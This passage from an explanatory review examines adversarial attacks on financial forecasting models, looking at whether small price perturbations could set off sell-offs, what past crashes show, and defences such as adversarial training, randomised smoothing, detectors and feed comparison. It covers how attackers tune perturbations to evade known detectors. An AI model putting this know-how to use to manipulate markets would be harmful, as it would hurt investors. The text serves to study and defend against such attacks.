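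Hofweber and colleagues expect a confident forecast to either trigger sales directly or produce strong recommendations to sell, which a person can follow, so their scenario doesn't require full automation. But a person can also question why the model predicts a steep fall on a day without bad news. A firm that knows how little its model explains has good reason not to risk much on a single forecast. Many shares also belong to index funds, which hold the whole market regardless of forecasts.

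### A steep forecast from small changes

The experiments offer little evidence that an attack can make a model forecast a steep fall. Luszczynski's downward attacks mostly flattened the forecasts, and in the six-price example, a forecast of −2% required 41 times the budget needed to reach zero. The scenario described by Hofweber and colleagues requires a perturbation small enough to be affordable and hard to notice, and a forecast extreme enough to make firms sell. These requirements conflict, and no experiment on an index forecaster shows that an attack can meet both.

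No one has shown that an attacker could make the required changes in a real market, either. Goldblum and colleagues came closest by simulating orders, but their simulation did not include other traders' reactions. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that other traders could undo a price change, or that an unrelated stock could move and spoil the pattern, but argue that many different perturbations would work, so an attacker could switch between them as prices change. This is plausible if the attacker can inspect the model, but otherwise each new perturbation would also have to transfer to it.

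Hofweber and colleagues describe a version of the attack aimed at a single company, which they consider easier and more likely because more people would have a motive. Existing experiments fit this version better, since Nehemya and colleagues, among others, attacked forecasts for individual stocks. It doesn't need a market-wide sell-off, but it still depends on real trades and on transfer to private models. Investors could also compare the company with its competitors and buy its shares if the fall looked unjustified.

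### How alike investors' models are

Hofweber and colleagues expect perturbations to transfer because firms train on largely the same public data. Financial authorities also worry about similar models, but their fear is that many firms will react alike to the same news and sell at the same time, which could happen without an attacker. *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, lists widespread use of similar models and training data as a possible source of correlated markets. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the case of traders who use a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

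Few authorities have measured how similar the models are. For its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, received 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Only a few had collected any data on AI-related market correlations. Some of that data came from asking firms to rank herding against other risks, which shows the firms' opinions rather than how similar their models are.

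The data on shared suppliers are better. In the UK survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. But two firms can rent servers from the same company and run different forecasters on them. Shared suppliers create other dangers, such as a failure that hits many firms at once. European Central Bank research found that a common technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). That finding is little help in judging whether a perturbation built on one forecaster would fool another.

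Officials have so far judged the danger to be small. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited, but warned that agents could amplify market swings even if each one works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank is studying this in Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets.

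Such simulations can show whether agents sell together when prices fall, but they wouldn't show whether a computed perturbation transfers from one model to another, since two models can react alike to a large fall and differently to a pattern of tiny changes. Evidence of herding is therefore mainly relevant to what happens after the first sales.

### From the first sales to a crash

Hofweber and colleagues argue that the first sales will lower the index, which "will verify the model's prediction and justify further sell-offs". But the model makes its next forecast from new prices, which now include a real fall. It will predict a further fall if it has learned momentum, but a rise if it has learned reversal. The perturbation may no longer matter by then, because the latest prices usually influence a forecast most and the sell-off has changed them.

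Whether the fall grows depends on how strongly investors react to falling prices. Suppose each fall leads to a further one k times as large, over some fixed interval such as half an hour. An initial fall d then grows to

d + kd + k²d + … = d / (1 − k).

If k is 1 or more, the fall continues until something else stops it. If k is less than 1, the fall has a limit, and the feedback makes returns predictable. When investors react to rises in the same way and k stays constant, the latest return explains a fraction k² of the variance in the next. The table assumes the first sales lower the index by 0.5%.

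| k | Total fall | Variance explained by the latest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 5.0% | 81% |

For the initial 0.5% fall to grow to 5%, feedback would have to be so strong that anyone could forecast the market from its last move. Real forecasters do much worse than that, and none in Upadhyay's test beat a forecast of no change over the next five minutes or the next two hours. So in normal conditions, feedback at these speeds must be weak.

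This argument has two gaps. Feedback that ends within seconds wouldn't show up in half-hourly returns. And k may be small nearly every day but large in rare moments of stress, which averages would hide.

### Fast falls, with and without a recovery

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was such a moment. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes a nervous market in which bad news from Europe had made buyers scarce by mid-afternoon. One firm's program then began to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion and equal to about 1.3% of the day's trading in that contract. Major indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official summary quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

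The program set its orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions only briefly, built up about 3,300 contracts and then quickly sold about 2,000 of them. Such trading adds to volume, so a program that follows volume sells faster. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall from futures to shares.

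The episode supports the premise that a limited amount of selling can cause a steep fall, but it supports the rest of the argument much less. The fall did not depend on a forecast, and Chilton stresses that there was "no one culprit", since the market was already under strain when the program started.

The 2010 flash crash also weakens the premise that the fall will last. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points but ended the day only 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Hofweber and colleagues think buyers will fail to correct a fall if nobody discovers its cause. Discovery would be hard, they say, because the forecasts come true, the attacker can manipulate each stock separately, and hardly anyone is looking for such an attack. But in 2010 buyers returned within minutes, almost five months before the final official findings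 came out on 30 September, as CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records. Buyers only had to think that prices were too low, without knowing why.

In 2013, by contrast, people discovered the cause almost at once. Prices fell after a false tweet about explosions from the Associated Press's account, then recovered within minutes as the agency and the White House denied the report. A computed pattern in prices contains no claim that anyone could deny, so the 2013 recovery is less reassuring than the recovery from the flash crash.

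Some sudden falls last. In October 1987 the Dow lost almost 23% in one day, according to Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?*, and took more than a year to recover that loss. Many institutions were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that sold index futures automatically as prices fell. The crash is the best historical support for the idea that similar rules at many firms can deepen a lasting fall. But those rules reacted to real price falls, without anyone manipulating their inputs.

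### Trading halts and other buyers

US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, or circuit breakers, after the 1987 crash. The thresholds are based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close, according to *Stock market circuit breakers* on the US government's investor education site. The second column uses a hypothetical close of 5,000.

| Fall | Index level | What happens |
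|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | 15-minute halt, if the fall occurs before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 4,350 | Another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | 4,000 | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Hofweber and colleagues write that it is hard to predict which safeguards would limit the damage, but a halt gives people time to check the news, question their models and place buy orders. The fall of May 2010 would have exceeded today's 7% threshold for a halt. During that fall, futures trading stopped for five seconds at 2:45 p.m. and prices began to recover soon afterwards, so even a brief pause may have helped.

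But a halt can't correct a forecast, and it won't stop a fall that has a real cause. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 dropped 7% within minutes of the opening on a Monday and triggered the first market-wide halt since 1997. It triggered another that Thursday. A 5% fall doesn't trigger a halt. The thresholds are based on the S&P 500, so a steep fall in the Nasdaq, the index in Hofweber and colleagues' scenario, would halt the market only if the S&P 500 also fell far enough.

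A price recovery depends on buyers who don't use the fooled forecasters. An investor who values a company by its expected profits has no reason to lower that value because of a pattern in recent prices. A $100 share expected to pay $5 a year indefinitely yields 5%. If the price falls to $80 and the expected payments stay the same, the share yields 6.25% and becomes more attractive. Traders who expect the price to rebound may also buy.

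These buyers can't always be relied on. In 2010, buyers who valued the market by its fundamentals bought some of the first contracts, according to FOW, but many other investors and trading firms held back. Some buyers may also suspect that the sellers are better informed. Hofweber and colleagues rely on this possibility when they suggest that investors could come to see the lower price as justified. The fall would last only if investors kept believing the lower price was justified as company results and economic data came in.

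### If the forecast comes true, was the model fooled?

Hofweber and colleagues say both that the attack misleads the models and that the models' predictions would be accurate. Both claims can be true because they compare the forecast with different outcomes. Suppose an index would have stayed at 5,000 if everyone had ignored the models. The models predict a 5% fall, firms sell, and the index drops to 4,750. The forecast matches what happened, but not what would have happened if nobody had acted on it.

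The model learned from past data in which certain price patterns came before falls, for reasons that had little to do with the model's own forecasts. The attacker reproduces one of these patterns when those reasons are absent. The model is fooled in the sense that its forecast of a fall then comes true only because people believe it.

The model's owner may still have profited from the forecast. A firm that sold at 5,000 can buy back at 4,750, while those who sold late take the loss. Whether the forecast was right also depends on its horizon. If the index returns to 5,000 the next day, a forecast of a fall within ten minutes was right, but a forecast of a fall over ten days was probably wrong, even if the same perturbation produced both.

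The sales also don't automatically make the forecast accurate. If they produce only a tenth of the predicted move, a forecast of −5% leads to a fall of 0.5%. The direction is right, but the forecast misses by 4.5 percentage points, and a firm that tracks its errors would notice. The attack stays hidden in the way Hofweber and colleagues describe only if the sales produce roughly the predicted fall.

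The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a belief that is false at first and comes true because people act on it. One of his examples was a sound bank that fails because its depositors expect it to. Suppose a bank owes $1 to each of 100 depositors. It has $20 in cash and loans that will eventually repay $90, but selling the loans in a hurry would bring in only $54. If everyone waits, the bank has $110 and can pay them all. If everyone asks for their money today, it can raise only $74, and 26 depositors get nothing. If more than 35 depositors withdraw early, the bank can't fully repay the rest, so anyone who expects a run has good reason to join it.

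Speed makes runs worse, and Barr's warning in November 2026 was partly that AI agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond.

A false forecast of a bank run can make the bank insolvent. Depositors have reason to rush, since those who arrive too late may get nothing, and the bank's hurried sales destroy value that would have paid the others. A false forecast of a market fall doesn't by itself make companies less profitable. Shareholders who don't sell still own the same share of the profits, and the falling price attracts buyers. A long slump could reduce profits by making it harder for companies to raise money or by frightening their customers, but the price would first have to stay low.

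Debt can deepen a fall in prices by forcing investors to sell. Suppose an investor buys $100 of shares with $80 of borrowed money and $20 of their own. If prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $90 and the investor's own stake falls to $10. The shares were worth five times the investor's stake before the fall and are now worth nine times as much as the stake. To get back to five, the investor has to sell $40 of shares, whatever the forecast. If many investors are in this position, their sales lower prices further and force others to sell.

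The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes a current example in government bonds, where hedge funds in several countries pursue similar strategies with borrowed money. Market intelligence suggests that sales by such funds contributed to the recent rise in French bond yields, which rise as bond prices fall. The effect has spread to other markets only to a limited extent so far.

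## Defences and what they cost

A firm can train its forecaster to be less sensitive to small changes in its inputs, clean the inputs before the model reads them, or look for altered data and refuse to forecast from it. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), which develops a detector for energy forecasters, sorts published defences in much the same way. All three act before anyone trades on the forecast, unlike trading halts. In markets, the useful signal is often as small as the perturbation, so a defence that removes one may remove the other.

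### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights w that minimise the average loss on past data. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after the worst perturbation within the budget:

min over w of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ].

In practice, the training program attacks the current model on a batch of inputs, for example with the iterative sign method, and then adjusts the weights so that the model forecasts the true outcomes from the altered inputs. It computes new perturbations for the next batch because the old ones no longer suit the adjusted weights.

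For a linear forecaster with squared error, the worst perturbation adds ε · S to the absolute error, where S is the sum of the absolute sensitivities, so the inner maximum is (|y − f(x)| + ε · S)². Training therefore has to balance fitting past data against keeping S small. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can be equivalent to ridge regression or the lasso, two standard methods that shrink a model's weights to keep it from fitting noise. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) reports that with a budget per value, the result resembles the lasso and sets some weights to exactly zero.

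In the six-price example, S was 0.90 for changes to prices. If all five returns had the average of the original weights, 0.03, the sensitivities would cancel at the four middle prices and S would fall to 0.06. The forecast would be +0.021% instead of +0.05%, but an attacker would need to change each price by 0.35% to bring it to zero, compared with 0.056% before.

Whether this smoother model predicts worse depends on which weights describe the market. The table shows how much of the variance in the next return each model explains, assuming that returns are independent and have equal variance.

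| True weights | Original model | Equal-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The five original weights | 4.75% | 0.45% |
| 0.03 on every return | −3.85% | 0.45% |

A negative figure means the model does worse than a constant forecast of zero. The smoother model loses nine tenths of what can be predicted if the jagged pattern of weights is real, but it is more accurate and harder to fool if the pattern is noise.

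### Why accuracy fell in one experiment and rose in another

Nehemya and colleagues retrained a forecaster on data in which up to 40% of the inputs carried their fixed perturbation, without changing the outcomes. At 40%, the retrained model forecast "increase" for about 70% of attacked inputs, down from over 90%, and its accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. If about half of its clean forecasts were still "increase", the retraining removed roughly half of the attack's effect but also lost roughly half of the model's advantage over guessing. They conclude that the method is unsuitable for trading.

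That conclusion is too broad. The retraining used one known perturbation and didn't compute new ones as the model changed, so it wasn't the min–max procedure above. If the perturbation works by changing the five-minute slope, these forecasters could learn to ignore it only by also ignoring the slope, which is their best predictor.

*Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training* reports the opposite result. It used two sets of US stocks to test a recurrent network with an attention layer, which gives some days more weight than others.

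| Training | Accuracy, 88 stocks | Accuracy, 50 stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.90% | 51.94% |
| With random perturbations | 55.08% | 52.43% |
| With adversarial perturbations | 57.20% | 53.05% |

Over five training runs, the standard network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.7 points on both datasets, so the gain of 2.3 points is more convincing than the gain of 1.1. But the larger gain comes from a test period of only three months. The experimenters also left out days on which a stock moved by less than about half a percent, which a trader couldn't identify in advance.

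The training program in this study adds the adversarial perturbations to the features in the network's last layer, just before the final weighted sum, rather than to the prices, because computing them for every day of input would take longer. The random perturbations went into the inputs, so the comparison doesn't show whether the computed direction or the choice of layer caused the difference in results.

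When the experimenters attacked both networks, the standard one lost a share of its accuracy over four times as large as the adversarially trained one did. But the paper defines its adversarial examples as changes to the last-layer features only, and if these attacks were also of that kind, the result is weak evidence of how the networks handle altered prices. Suppose adversarial training doubles all the last-layer features. Every forecast then doubles too, so a feature change of fixed size reverses fewer of them. A price change, however, also has twice the effect on each forecast, so it reverses exactly as many as before. Some of the adversarially trained network's apparent robustness may have come from such scaling, since its outputs ranged from about −0.6 to 0.6, compared with −0.2 to 0.3 for the standard network.

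Both results fit the table of true weights. The attention network was fitting noise. Its loss on new data didn't improve during standard training, and an ordinary penalty on large weights didn't help. Adversarial training helped it by acting as another form of regularisation, which keeps a model from learning accidental patterns. Nehemya and colleagues' forecasters had learned a strong pattern that also held on new data, and the retraining weakened it. So adversarial training doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but a gain in accuracy isn't evidence that a model is protected against altered prices.

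*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* applied min–max training to inputs, against an attacker who knows both the forecaster and its detector. The table gives average errors on three of the paper's datasets, none of which are financial.

| Data | Clean error, before | Clean error, after | Error under attack, before | Error under attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.01206 | 0.01274 | 0.06922 | 0.06549 |
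| River flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 |

Clean error fell on river flow, births and a fourth dataset, electricity use (from 48.18 to 46.36). The paper attributes this to reduced overfitting. On traffic, the training made the model about 5% more accurate under attack and about 6% less accurate without one. The river forecaster became more accurate both with and without the attack, but the error that the attack added grew from 1.44 to 2.75.

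Research on hedging has found similar results. Hedging programs choose trades that offset the risk of a position rather than make forecasts, but they use similar data. In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025), adversarial training improved results for all five companies when the training data came from one fixed market model, but for only three when the data already covered a range of market conditions. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) also found that the gains from its newer method depend on the stock.

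### Smoothing and certified bounds

Averaging is a simple way to clean the input. If the forecaster in the six-price example replaces each price with the mean of that price and the one before it, the zigzag perturbation almost cancels out, lowering the forecast by 0.0025 points instead of 0.09. But averaging also smooths the real moves from one price to the next. If the five original weights are right and the firm doesn't retrain the model, the model explains 1% of the variance in the next return instead of 4.75%.

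Randomised smoothing leaves the prices alone and averages forecasts instead. The program makes many copies of the input, adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs the forecaster on each copy and combines the results. For a classifier, this comes with a proof. If a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, receives the class "increase", then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

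σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority class, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) gives this formula, which goes back to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. Researchers call such a bound certified because it holds against every attack of that size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

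The guarantee is small when the forecast is close to the boundary, as most return forecasts are. With noise of 0.1% and p = 54%, the certified norm is 0.01%, which covers a change of only 0.001% to each of 100 inputs. With p = 99%, the norm is 0.23%, or 0.023% per input.

Randomised smoothing does not make a linear forecaster more robust, because the noise averages out and leaves the forecast unchanged. In the six-price example, with noise of 0.1%, the model predicts a rise for 90% of the noisy copies, and the certified norm is 0.13%. This equals the size of the smallest perturbation that brings the original forecast to zero, so the certificate measures the model's weakness but does not reduce it. Smoothing can help a neural network, whose response to a price may change sharply over a range smaller than the noise.

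*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* extends the method to forecasters that output a distribution. It proves that a small perturbation shifts the smoothed distribution, measured by the average change in its quantiles, by at most

(1/σ) · ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr

per unit of L2 norm. Here G is the distribution function of the smoothed forecast and φ is the standard normal density. If the forecast is normal with standard deviation s, the bound works out to s/σ.

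Suppose s is 0.2% and the attacker can change six prices by 0.1% each, a change with a norm of 0.24%. At this rate, the firm needs noise of about 1% on every price, five times the size of a typical return, to guarantee that the forecast moves by less than 0.05 points. That much noise would largely average out the network's responses to finer patterns, whether those patterns were weaknesses or useful signals. Less noise may still protect a particular model in practice, but without the proof's guarantee.

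The paper's experiments used DeepAR, a recurrent forecaster, on data that included exchange rates, traffic and electricity use. Smoothing reduced the error under moderate and large attacks in most cases, but sometimes raised it slightly under small ones. Training on noisy data helped more consistently, at every attack size, and also tended to improve accuracy without an attack, as regularisation would. In the plotted results, the smoothing noise had a standard deviation equal to half of each value. Exchange rates rarely move by 1% in a day, and the study measured errors in the predicted level, so it doesn't show whether a forecast of *direction* would still be accurate with so much noise.

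For forecasters that take many series as input, *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* uses smoothing and a version of min–max training in which a second model learns sparse perturbations while the forecaster learns to resist them. It reports that both defences worked better than the baselines.

### Detecting altered data

Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors on the exact perturbation they would have to find, which gave the detectors a large advantage. One compared each input with its nearest neighbours in the training data, and the other was a neural network. The perturbation was present in 10% of the test inputs. The nearest-neighbour detector failed to find these inputs. The neural network found more, but raised so many false alarms that Nehemya and colleagues call it unreliable. Both detectors got worse over the six weeks, so a firm would have to retrain them every few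 weeks.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, where attacks are presumably much rarer than one input in ten. Suppose a detector catches 80% of altered inputs and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. If 10% of inputs are altered, 31% of its alarms are correct, but if one input in 10,000 is altered, only 0.04% are correct.

Luszczynski trained a four-layer convolutional network to tell real price series from altered ones. It was right 52% of the time for the endpoint slope attack and 56% for the fitted slope attack. These figures match 75 and 81 correct answers on a test of 72 real and 72 altered series. Guessing would give 72 on average, with a standard deviation of 6, so neither result is clearly better than chance. The network put most series, real and altered alike, in the same class. This was only one small detector, and a better one might still find changes of up to 2% in daily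 prices.

The same kind of detector was right 93% of the time on the price histories that Luszczynski's other network had generated from scratch. Those series were easy to recognise because they closely resembled each other.

Luszczynski didn't try adversarial training, because the forecasting setup would have needed a separate file for every altered 100-day window. Adversarial training itself doesn't require this, and Luszczynski says somebody should still test it.

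A detector can be useful even if it never catches anyone, because an attacker has to keep the changes small to avoid an alarm. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* measured this on electricity data, again with an attacker who knows the detector and its threshold. With a detector that checks how well a neural network can reconstruct the input, the attacker could raise the trained forecaster's average error from 46 to 225 without an alarm. With a simpler detector based on forecast errors, the attacker could raise it only to 108. The paper rates the reconstruction detector higher because each unit of perturbation adds less error with it. A firm would probably care more about the total error an attacker can cause without an alarm, and the simpler detector did better on that measure. The simpler detector also raised only two or three false alarms a year, compared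 with four or five a month for the reconstruction detector.

*Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) adds repair and auditing to detection for large pretrained forecasters in energy markets, where false meter readings could lead to bad market decisions. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on time series, observe that defences often trade off robustness, accuracy and computation. Even a good detector may be too slow for fast trading.

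### Comparing feeds and adding a second view

The simplest defence that Nehemya and colleagues propose is to collect the same prices from several brokers and discard any that don't match. This can stop an attacker who tampers with one broker's data or one firm's connection, but not one who moves prices through real trades.

Brokers charge for the data needed to compare their price feeds, and the feeds differ even when nobody has tampered with them. If a stock's price typically moves by 0.05% in a minute and two feeds close their minutes ten seconds apart, their closing prices will typically differ by about 0.02%, the average size of Nehemya and colleagues' perturbation. Regulators can compare the feeds afterwards, when delays no longer matter.

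Comparing feeds doesn't catch malware that alters the inputs inside the forecasting software after they arrive, an attack Luszczynski describes. A firm can detect changes to its software by comparing its hash (a short fingerprint of the files) with the one the developer published. But if a member of the development team planted the malware, the published hash would be computed from the infected files and the two would match. Luszczynski sees code review as the only clear protection in that case.

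Another form of redundancy is showing a model the same data in two ways. In *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, Ma (2026) turned 15 days of gold prices from the Shanghai Gold Exchange into two images, a price-and-volume chart and a grid of 15 technical indicators. Image networks then predicted whether the price would rise or fall the next day. The main attack tests used only days with a move of at least 0.6%.

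The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual directions, where 1 means every forecast is right, 0 is no better than chance and −1 means every forecast is wrong. A "step" is the smallest brightness change an ordinary image file can record. The two-image models process each image separately and combine the results at the end.

| Network | Images it reads | Image attacked | No attack | Quarter of a step | One step |
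|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Chart | Chart | 0.109 | 0.054 | −0.088 |
| Small | Both | Chart | 0.121 | 0.081 | −0.029 |
| Small | Both | Indicators | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| Small | Both | Both | 0.121 | 0.071 | −0.072 |
| ResNet-18 | Indicators | Indicators | 0.082 | −0.999 | −1.000 |
| ResNet-18 | Both | Both | 0.095 | −0.983 | −1.000 |

The second image helped the small network when the attack changed only the indicators, but it helped much less when the attack changed both images. ResNet-18, a larger network first trained on photographs, got nearly every forecast wrong after the attack used the actual outcomes to make changes of a quarter of a step.

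Changes this small may also be easy to remove. If the original pixels sit on whole steps, saving the altered chart as an ordinary image file would round away any change smaller than half a step, though changes of a full step would survive.

Ma presents the attacks as a stress test of the images, not as a realistic market attack. Both images are drawn from the same prices, so someone who altered those prices would normally change both, and the second image helped least when both were changed. The second image offers more protection against a fault in the software that draws one of them.

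### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

In the min–max formula, the attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the model's final weights. A test that reuses a perturbation chosen before those weights were final makes the defence look stronger than it is.

In the six-price example, averaging neighbouring prices removes 72% of the attack's effect. The best perturbation for the model with averaging, using the same budget per price, lowers the forecast by 0.025 points. Testing with only the original zigzag would overstate the defence, because that zigzag was computed for the model without averaging. With averaging, it lowers the forecast by only 0.0025 points, which would look like a 97% reduction.

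In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested models that forecast from news and found that two of the strongest published defences each stopped a fabricated article, but failed once the attacker adapted the attack to them.

A weak attack can also make a forecaster look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* reports a case on the US births data, with an untrained defence and a detector based on forecast errors. A gradient attack raised the error only from 379.1 to 379.5, which would suggest that the forecaster was almost invulnerable. An attack that used the true future values but no gradient raised the error to 922.4.

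Keeping a defended model secret offers limited protection, since adversarially trained surrogates can produce perturbations that transfer better, at least between image classifiers. Zeng and colleagues note that researchers still test many defences for financial AI on simplified benchmarks instead of under real operating conditions. Of the market experiments in this section, Ma's comes closest to the right test, because each attack used the gradient of the defended model. Nehemya and colleagues state that they assumed an attacker who can't adapt. Their attack success rate of about 70% after retraining is therefore for an old perturbation that the model had trained on. A new perturbation computed for the retrained model could do better.
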